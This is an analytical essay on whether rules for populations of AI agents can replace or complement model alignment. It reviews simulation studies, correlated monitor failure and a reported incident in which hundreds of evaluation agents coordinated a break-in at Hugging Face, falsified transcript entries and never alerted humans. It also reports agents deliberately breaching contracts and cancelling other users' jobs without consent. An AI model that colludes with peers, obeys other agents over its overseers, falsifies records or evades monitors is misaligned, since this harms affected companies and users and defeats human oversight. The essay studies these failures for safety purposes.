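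One of the strategies punished excessive generosity as well as selfishness, on the reasoning that unconditional givers help exploiters survive. It also refused to share with four others that had themselves refused to share with the selfish strategy. Norm enforcers have a similar problem, since strict rules about partners' rules can exclude harmless farms. Glass notes that a model interpreting prose may also misread it, and that a strategy loses much more when others misread it than from its own mistakes.

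In Glass's game, a neutral model carried out each document as written, so nobody could break a published promise, but agents that act for themselves can. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested whether language models kept contracts they had agreed to with cooperative partners. Two of the strongest models earned more than a rule-abiding supplier by breaking their contracts, in up to 42% of games. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 93.6% of customers' breaches as deliberate. Making the terms easier to satisfy didn't reduce breaches.

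Anthropic publishes much of the constitution it writes for Claude, but Chassang acknowledges that an outsider can't easily check that the text governs each decision, and that a full check might expose trade secrets. He suggests that agents could instead judge partners by their observed choices, which would work only if agents couldn't easily take new identities. He also warns that refusing to trade is useless as a sanction against a large producer that no longer needs partners.

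### Rules from an outside optimiser

Chassang wrote the starting constitutions himself and let them drift. Two studies presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference, instead used evolution to write better ones. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) put six agents in two teams on a small grid, where they gathered wood, stone and gems for building projects. Every ten turns an overseer eliminated the agent that had contributed least, so at most two of the six survived all 40 turns.

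The researchers scored each society as 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict. Because only a third of the agents could survive, the maximum score was 0.6. Over 30 rounds, a language model proposed changes to the rulebook, tested them in the simulation and built on the versions that scored best.

| Rulebook | Score | Productivity | Turns spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
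| Attack, hoard and look after yourself | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude in one attempt | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The best rulebook had seven rules in strict order of priority. The first required agents to deposit any resource their team needed before doing anything else. Agents with the "honest" rule often stopped while carrying wood to announce where they had found it. Agents under the evolved rules could predict their teammates' actions, so they had little need to talk.

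Kumar and colleagues present this as evidence that specific rules work better than abstract principles. It is good evidence for this game, but the comparison was uneven. The evolved rulebook was developed over many trial runs in the same environment, whereas the three general principles told agents to gather and deposit resources but not when to deposit them or which to collect first. Most of the evolved rules are also instructions for playing the game well. In Ostrom's terms they are operational rules, and none of them specifies who may change the others.

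### Should agents write their own rules?

Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, compared the same kind of outside optimiser with agents that made their own rules. The agents started with no rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, which needed a simple majority to pass. The researchers call this deliberation, but they had switched off the debate stage, so the agents only proposed and voted.

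They ran 180 simulations, half of them across three settings. The evolved rules scored higher than the agents' own rules on the grid (0.458 against 0.319) and in a public goods game (0.472 against 0.376). In a market where pairs of agents bartered goods, neither method did significantly better than having no rules. A good trade depends on what each side privately wants, and a general rule can't supply that information.

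The other 90 runs changed the multiplier, m, in the public goods game. Each player receives ten tokens a round and may put some into a pool, which the game multiplies by m and divides equally among the players. When m is 1.5, full contributions make everyone richer, although each player would gain by holding back. When m is 0.75, every token in the pool loses a quarter of its value. The researchers kept using the rulebook they had evolved for m = 1.5.

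| Multiplier | No rules | Agents' own rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

Agents followed the evolved rulebook's instruction to contribute all ten tokens every round, even when doing so made them poorer. Agents that wrote their own rules could see the multiplier, and at every setting they did better than agents with no rules.

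The middle row shows that cooperation doesn't explain all of the evolved rules' lead. When m is 1, the pool pays out exactly what goes in, so contributions can't change the group's total wealth. The evolved rules still scored well above no rules, perhaps because agents wasted fewer turns.

Niranjani and colleagues emphasise that the evolved rulebook included punishment by other players, while self-governing agents never adopted it in 30 runs. Under the evolved rule, an agent spends one of its own tokens to fine a player that contributed less than ten. The researchers conclude that groups are reluctant to pass sanctions against their own members. Their data point to a different explanation, because the agents adopted administrative penalties, such as automatic deductions, in 29 of the 30 runs. Nothing in the simulation carried these penalties out.

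The results also do not establish that punishment made the evolved rules work. Agents spent no tokens on punishment in any of the public goods runs. The threat of it may have led them to contribute, or they may simply have followed the instruction to do so. Running the same rulebook without the punishment rule would help distinguish between these explanations.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a fishery and could pass laws that took effect. They wrote the laws as short programs, tested them, and voted. When fish were plentiful, nobody starved in 75% of runs with self-government and 52.5% without it, although the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. When the fishery couldn't feed all five, nobody starved in 2.5% of runs with self-government and in none without it.

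The agents in this experiment were reluctant to punish their own members. They passed 35.4% of proposed catch limits but only 1.6% of laws whose preview named an agent to be expelled. Rehm then put different versions of one expulsion law to a vote. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Most voters in the delayed case described the expulsion in their own words, so they had understood the law. Telling voters that expulsion required a documented violation and a prior warning reduced support for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, while telling them that the expelled agent would die reduced it by only 10.

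Chassang's farms avoid this obstacle because each one decides alone whether to trade, without having to win a vote. But when individual partners refuse an agent, it has no hearing or appeal. Rehm found that giving the community a reserve of resources at the start was a gentler remedy for scarcity. It raised the share of runs without starvation to 27.5%, and in nearly all of those runs the agents kept all five members.

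### Inclusion and flexibility in simulated societies

Elkins and colleagues estimated that the most inclusive national constitutions last several times as long as the least inclusive. The optimiser's better results don't contradict this, because the simulations measured performance over 40 to 80 turns and didn't test whether the evolved rulebook would last. No agent could replace it or leave. To test whether participants defend rules because they helped to write them, an experiment has to let them abandon rules they dislike. These agents also all ran on one model, which may follow the rules in its prompt whoever wrote them, so agents from rival operators would be a better test.

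The reversal at the lower multiplier supports flexibility at least as much as it supports inclusion, because the study varied both at once. The agents' own rules could change every ten turns, while the evolved rulebook stayed fixed. An outside drafter might have won again if it had repeated its search when the multiplier changed. Participation still has a practical advantage, since the people or agents living under a rule are often the first to notice that conditions have changed. Niranjani and colleagues suggest evolving an initial rulebook and then letting agents amend it.

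Conditional enforcement is flexible in a different way. A pragmatic farm relaxes its restrictions without amending or reinterpreting them, because the constitution already specifies when they apply. It works like an emergency clause that takes effect automatically, without a leader declaring an emergency. But whoever reports the average share of beer can switch enforcement on or off, so the count must be honest. The condition can also let a rule survive while the people it was meant to protect get less, as happened with presidential term limits in Latin America.

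The farms could rewrite their constitutions every round, which is closer to what Elkins and colleagues mean by flexibility, and their commitments to humans weakened through these rewrites. For national constitutions, a workable amendment procedure seems to prevent a worse outcome, replacement. Chassang's farms had no amendment procedure, since one model could edit a farm's seed notes and its duties to humans in the same pass without anyone else's consent. A safer design would let agents update their notes freely but require other farms, or the humans, to agree before a principle about sharing or trade is changed.

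## Whether rules for the population can replace aligned models

The agents in those simulations made rules because researchers gave them a procedure for making them. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations made rules that nobody had asked for. About 1,200 agents began exchanging messages, though they were supposed to work alone, and about 700 joined the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of them were trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

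OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August, describe how the agents behaved. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the second report with a colleague from Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public details from the report.

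### Rules the agents made for themselves

Within a few days the agents had working conventions for shared property. Files had owners, and any agent could post HOLD, STOP or VETO. When one owner fell silent and a file its team needed disappeared, a teammate looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, allowed time for a veto and then replaced the file. The owner later thanked the teammate. Other agents were less careful. One gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan and then went ahead. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures, although METR found one that seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

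These rules helped the agents misbehave more effectively, but they also set some limits. One agent proposed emailing a stranger to get access to data and asked the others to approve or veto the idea. A peer vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the first agent complied. But the peer was posting under the same name as the agent that had found the credentials for the intrusion.

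A small minority of agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical", and reports that a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. Of the 533 agents that METR counted as having used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued.

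An agent that refused to join the attack did not stop the others. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. If each of the 1,200 agents had had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting the others, the chance of at least one report would have been 99.8% (1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰). The agents that considered reporting mostly thought it wasn't their task or saw no way to do it. An obvious reporting channel and an instruction to use it might therefore have made a few agents' scruples much more effective.

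The agents also had a lot in common. About 95% of them ran on a single research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set of 198 (out of 898 in the evaluation) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Hundreds of copies of a very persistent model were stuck on the same kind of problem at the same time.

### Sanctions for agents with unknown goals

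Pierucci and colleagues want to move safety guarantees from training to institutions that operate while agents are running. They ask which environments make compliance an agent's best choice, rather than which training methods produce compliant answers. They describe this as a complement to training on human feedback, so they don't propose replacing aligned models. But they expect training to offer less protection as agents get better at planning and deception.

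The best argument from proponents of population rules is that developers can't see which goal a model has learned. They cite an experiment with the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and ignored the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had produced the same behaviour during training. A sanction can work without anyone knowing which goal the agent has, if it outweighs what the agent gains by breaking the rule.

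Osmond (2026), in *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn*, summarises their argument about cost. Testing 1,000 agents individually and in every pair takes 500,500 checks (1,000 + 1,000 × 999/2). A regulator that relied on institutions would check the rulebook once and then monitor 1,000 agents. The saving is smaller than it looks because a monitor that examines each agent separately can miss a plan that is recognisable only from several agents' combined actions.

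In the Cournot experiment, fines cut severe market division from half of the runs to about one in 18. The July agents would have been harder to deter. Many were willing to fail their own task to help the others. Organisers recruited agents that had little computing budget left, and told some that they had already spoiled their own score and had nothing to lose. They were right about the incentives, because a lower score can't deter an agent that already expects to fail. A fine would still hurt the operator, but it helps only if the operator can control the agent.

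Sanctions also depend on accurate records. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. All of them looked like small tests, though METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful falsification. The Controller in the Cournot experiment kept a log that the firms could not change, and institutions for more capable agents would need the same protection.

OpenAI's follow-up tests provide better support for institutions. The July evaluations lacked many of the safeguards on the company's public products. When OpenAI later tested a model with the software and standing instructions used in production, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors, which read models' reasoning, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems,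 though it made that estimate knowing what the monitors needed to find.

A model's surroundings matter a great deal. But standing instructions work only on a model that is inclined to follow them, so some of the hundredfold drop may come from the model's existing alignment. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for stopping when a task is broken and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

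### Acceptable agents that do worse together

Törnberg wants both aligned models and institutions, as do Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a 2026 ICML workshop. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point to resources that agents share, such as databases, codebases and computing power. Each agent can take an amount that seems reasonable for its own user and still help exhaust the supply. This can happen without any agent having a bad goal, so correcting individual goals wouldn't obviously prevent it.

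Two experiments support them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers, on the same job. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 a patient and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000.

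No program could meet both targets. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. To meet the treatment target, even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of them, at an average cost of $1,445. Within the cost target, it could treat only 14 and would miss half the cases. The task therefore measured which goal the agents gave up. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

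Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who tested only single agents, or tested teams on only one task, couldn't have predicted these results.

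The likely cause is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix it once they knew. In a regression, these three differences accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap. They explained much less of the gap in the news task, and another Claude model did the classifying, so the percentage is less certain than the gap itself.

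The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out what a safe system required and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change anybody's work. Across the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught to 32 points above the ordinary team's, while a single agent's share was 24 points above it. In the news task, it brought every model except Opus 4.6 to within a few points of the single agent. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat or having agents review one another's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

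A developer could argue, with some justification, that these models aren't aligned well enough and that training should teach them to look beyond their own part of the job. But Srinivasan and colleagues point out that developers have good reason to train agents to stay within their assignments. The July agents caused serious harm by going far outside theirs. Training every agent to intervene more readily may fix the sepsis team's failure but make another break-in more likely. A rule that gives one agent wider authority avoids this tradeoff, because the others can remain cautious.

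The nine agents in a team shared a job and an owner. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied the case closer to an open ecosystem, in which each agent serves a different user. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. Each time, they compared a group of agents, one for each user, with a single agent that served everybody. The results for Claude Opus 5 were as follows:

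| Setting | Separate agents | One agent for everybody | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | 30% of the best possible value | 64% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Programmers share a queue before a deadline | 81% | 92% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Patients' agents seek urgent appointments | 70.5% of patients dealt with properly | 84.3% | Three standing instructions, which raised the figure to 95.3% |
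| Friends share an order or booking | One user's request met about half as often as by the single agent | – | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

Part of this gap comes from scattered information. The single agent could see every request, while the separate agents had to ask. However, messaging didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better when they couldn't message each other (81.0% against 69.5% on the same cases), perhaps because they could still read shared notes about the patients. When the shared computing budget had 16 users instead of four, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

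The remedies also had to fit the problem. Having a lead protected the computing budget in all but the largest groups, but made almost no difference to the shared orders. In those orders, agents nearly always sent the user's request to the agent that was checking out, but that agent received it in time in only 47–67% of cases. When failed orders were rerun with Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded with no changes, 47.4% when only a lead could check out, and 73.1% when checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages. Written house rules against hasty checkouts helped much less than the single-agent arrangement.

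This last result is useful for open ecosystems, where nobody can merge everyone's agents into one or appoint a lead that all of them will obey. The company that runs the shopping cart can still decide when the checkout button works, without knowing whose agents are using the cart or how the developers trained them.

A group can also get good results while its agents behave badly. Agents running on OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 did this 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 never did. Paliskara and colleagues found that runs with such interference usually scored higher. In an ecosystem of mixed models, users with considerate agents could lose out so that everyone else's work runs more efficiently. A market therefore also needs rules about whose property an agent may touch.

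### When the enforcers share the fault

A sceptic can accept these results and still argue that institutions work only if most agents, and those who enforce the rules, are already aligned. Every remedy in the two studies relied on agents that tried to do the job properly. A safety lead with the July agents' priorities would have used its authority to protect the cheating. In Chassang's farming game, norm enforcers start to lose once selfish farms exceed a third of the population. The July agents relied on one another for vetoes, and most of those who could have vetoed the intrusion joined it.

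What most agents want matters only when the agents enforce the rules themselves. A payment network can refuse a purchase above a set limit even if every agent in the market wants it to go through. The enforcer still has to be trustworthy, but a short program with fixed limits is much easier to check than a thousand language models. Many monitoring jobs are too complicated for anything simpler than a language model, though, and this advantage shrinks when the enforcer is one too.

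A simple calculation shows why the enforcer's independence matters. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of committing a breach on any day, and a monitor catches 90% of breaches. On average, ten breaches occur each day and one goes undetected. With N agents, a daily breach probability of p and a detection rate of d, the expected number of undetected breaches per day is N × p × (1 − d).

Alignment and monitoring are interchangeable in this formula. Better training that cuts p from 1% to 0.1% and better monitoring that raises d from 90% to 99% each leave one undetected breach every ten days. If the formula were always right, rules could replace alignment wherever monitoring was cheaper than training.

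But it assumes that the detection rate stays at 90% whatever causes the breach, and it gives only an average, which can hide a very bad day. Suppose instead that all the agents run on one model, and that on one day in 100 something triggers the same fault in all of them.

| | Undetected breaches per day, on average | Undetected breaches on the worst day in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents fail independently | 1 | About 4 |
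| Agents all fail on the same day | 1 | 100 |
| Agents all fail on the same day, and the monitor has the same fault | 10 | 1,000 |

In the middle case the average is unchanged, but the harm comes all at once. Staff who may have gone weeks without an alarm have 900 in one day. They can't overlook the problem, so they may be able to shut everything down. In the last case there are no alarms, so the operators have no reason to think anything is wrong.

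A monitor may share only some of the agents' faults. If it cannot detect 10% of breaches and catches 90% of the others, 1.9 a day go undetected, almost double the original number. Adding a second, fully independent monitor with 90% detection would cut this to 0.19, but adding copies of the first monitor could never cut it below 1.

METR ran into this problem during its investigation. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so it had them analysed by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the July agents. The analysing agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were examining. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and the analysing agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had overstated the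 concern because the agent's peers on the message board had approved the change. METR believes that better prompts can reduce such errors, but it couldn't rule out that the analysing agents had deceived it deliberately.

Agents can fail together without a hidden flaw, because a sensible response can become harmful if everyone makes it. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compared how people and AI agents responded to a forecast about other drivers. It reports that 129 of 240 human participants averaged journeys of under an hour, while no agent did. People's responses were more varied, which may have helped to spread them across the roads, though the experiment didn't test this separately. In one mixed group with many agents, people averaged 44 minutes and agents averaged 80.

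A simple rule can sometimes supply the variety that agents' choices lack. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. If all nine choose the larger service, they complete only six. If each picks at random with the best possible odds, they complete 7.4 on average. The researchers gave agents random numbers to use in their choice, without changing the models or ordering any agent to pick a particular service. Groups did markedly better when each agent got a different number than when all nine got the same one, even though agents chose the larger service about as often in both cases.

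### When rules substitute, complement or fail

The answer depends on the harm in question and on who controls the point where a rule applies:

- **Rules can substitute for alignment** when a harmful act has to pass through something the agents don't control and a simple check can recognise it. A spending limit stops careless and malicious agents alike. Missed breaches also have to be tolerable. One undetected breach a day might mean 365 unwanted jackets a year, which a shop can refund, but nobody would accept 365 break-ins.
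- **Rules complement alignment** when agents are willing to behave well but lack information, authority or a way to coordinate. The safety lead, the clinic's instructions and the random numbers all worked this way. A channel for reporting other agents would too, if the agents were willing to use it.
- **Rules fail** when the enforcers share the agents' faults, when agents can alter the evidence, when the penalty falls on nobody who minds it, or when the harm is complete before anyone can respond.

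A single purchase can involve more than one of these conditions. The card network can cap what a hijacked agent spends, but the shop can't easily tell whether the customer wanted the jacket that the agent chose. A cap would also have limited what GPT-4o lost to planted instructions in Microsoft's simulated marketplace, but it would not have made the model better at choosing what to buy.

Nobody has yet tested both well-aligned and badly aligned models under both good and bad rules in a market that any operator can join. OpenAI's comparison comes closest, but one company controlled all the agents and changed their instructions and the surrounding software at the same time. The two group studies changed the rules but kept the same model, so they can show that rules improve the conduct of acceptable agents, but not how much bad intent the same rules could restrain.
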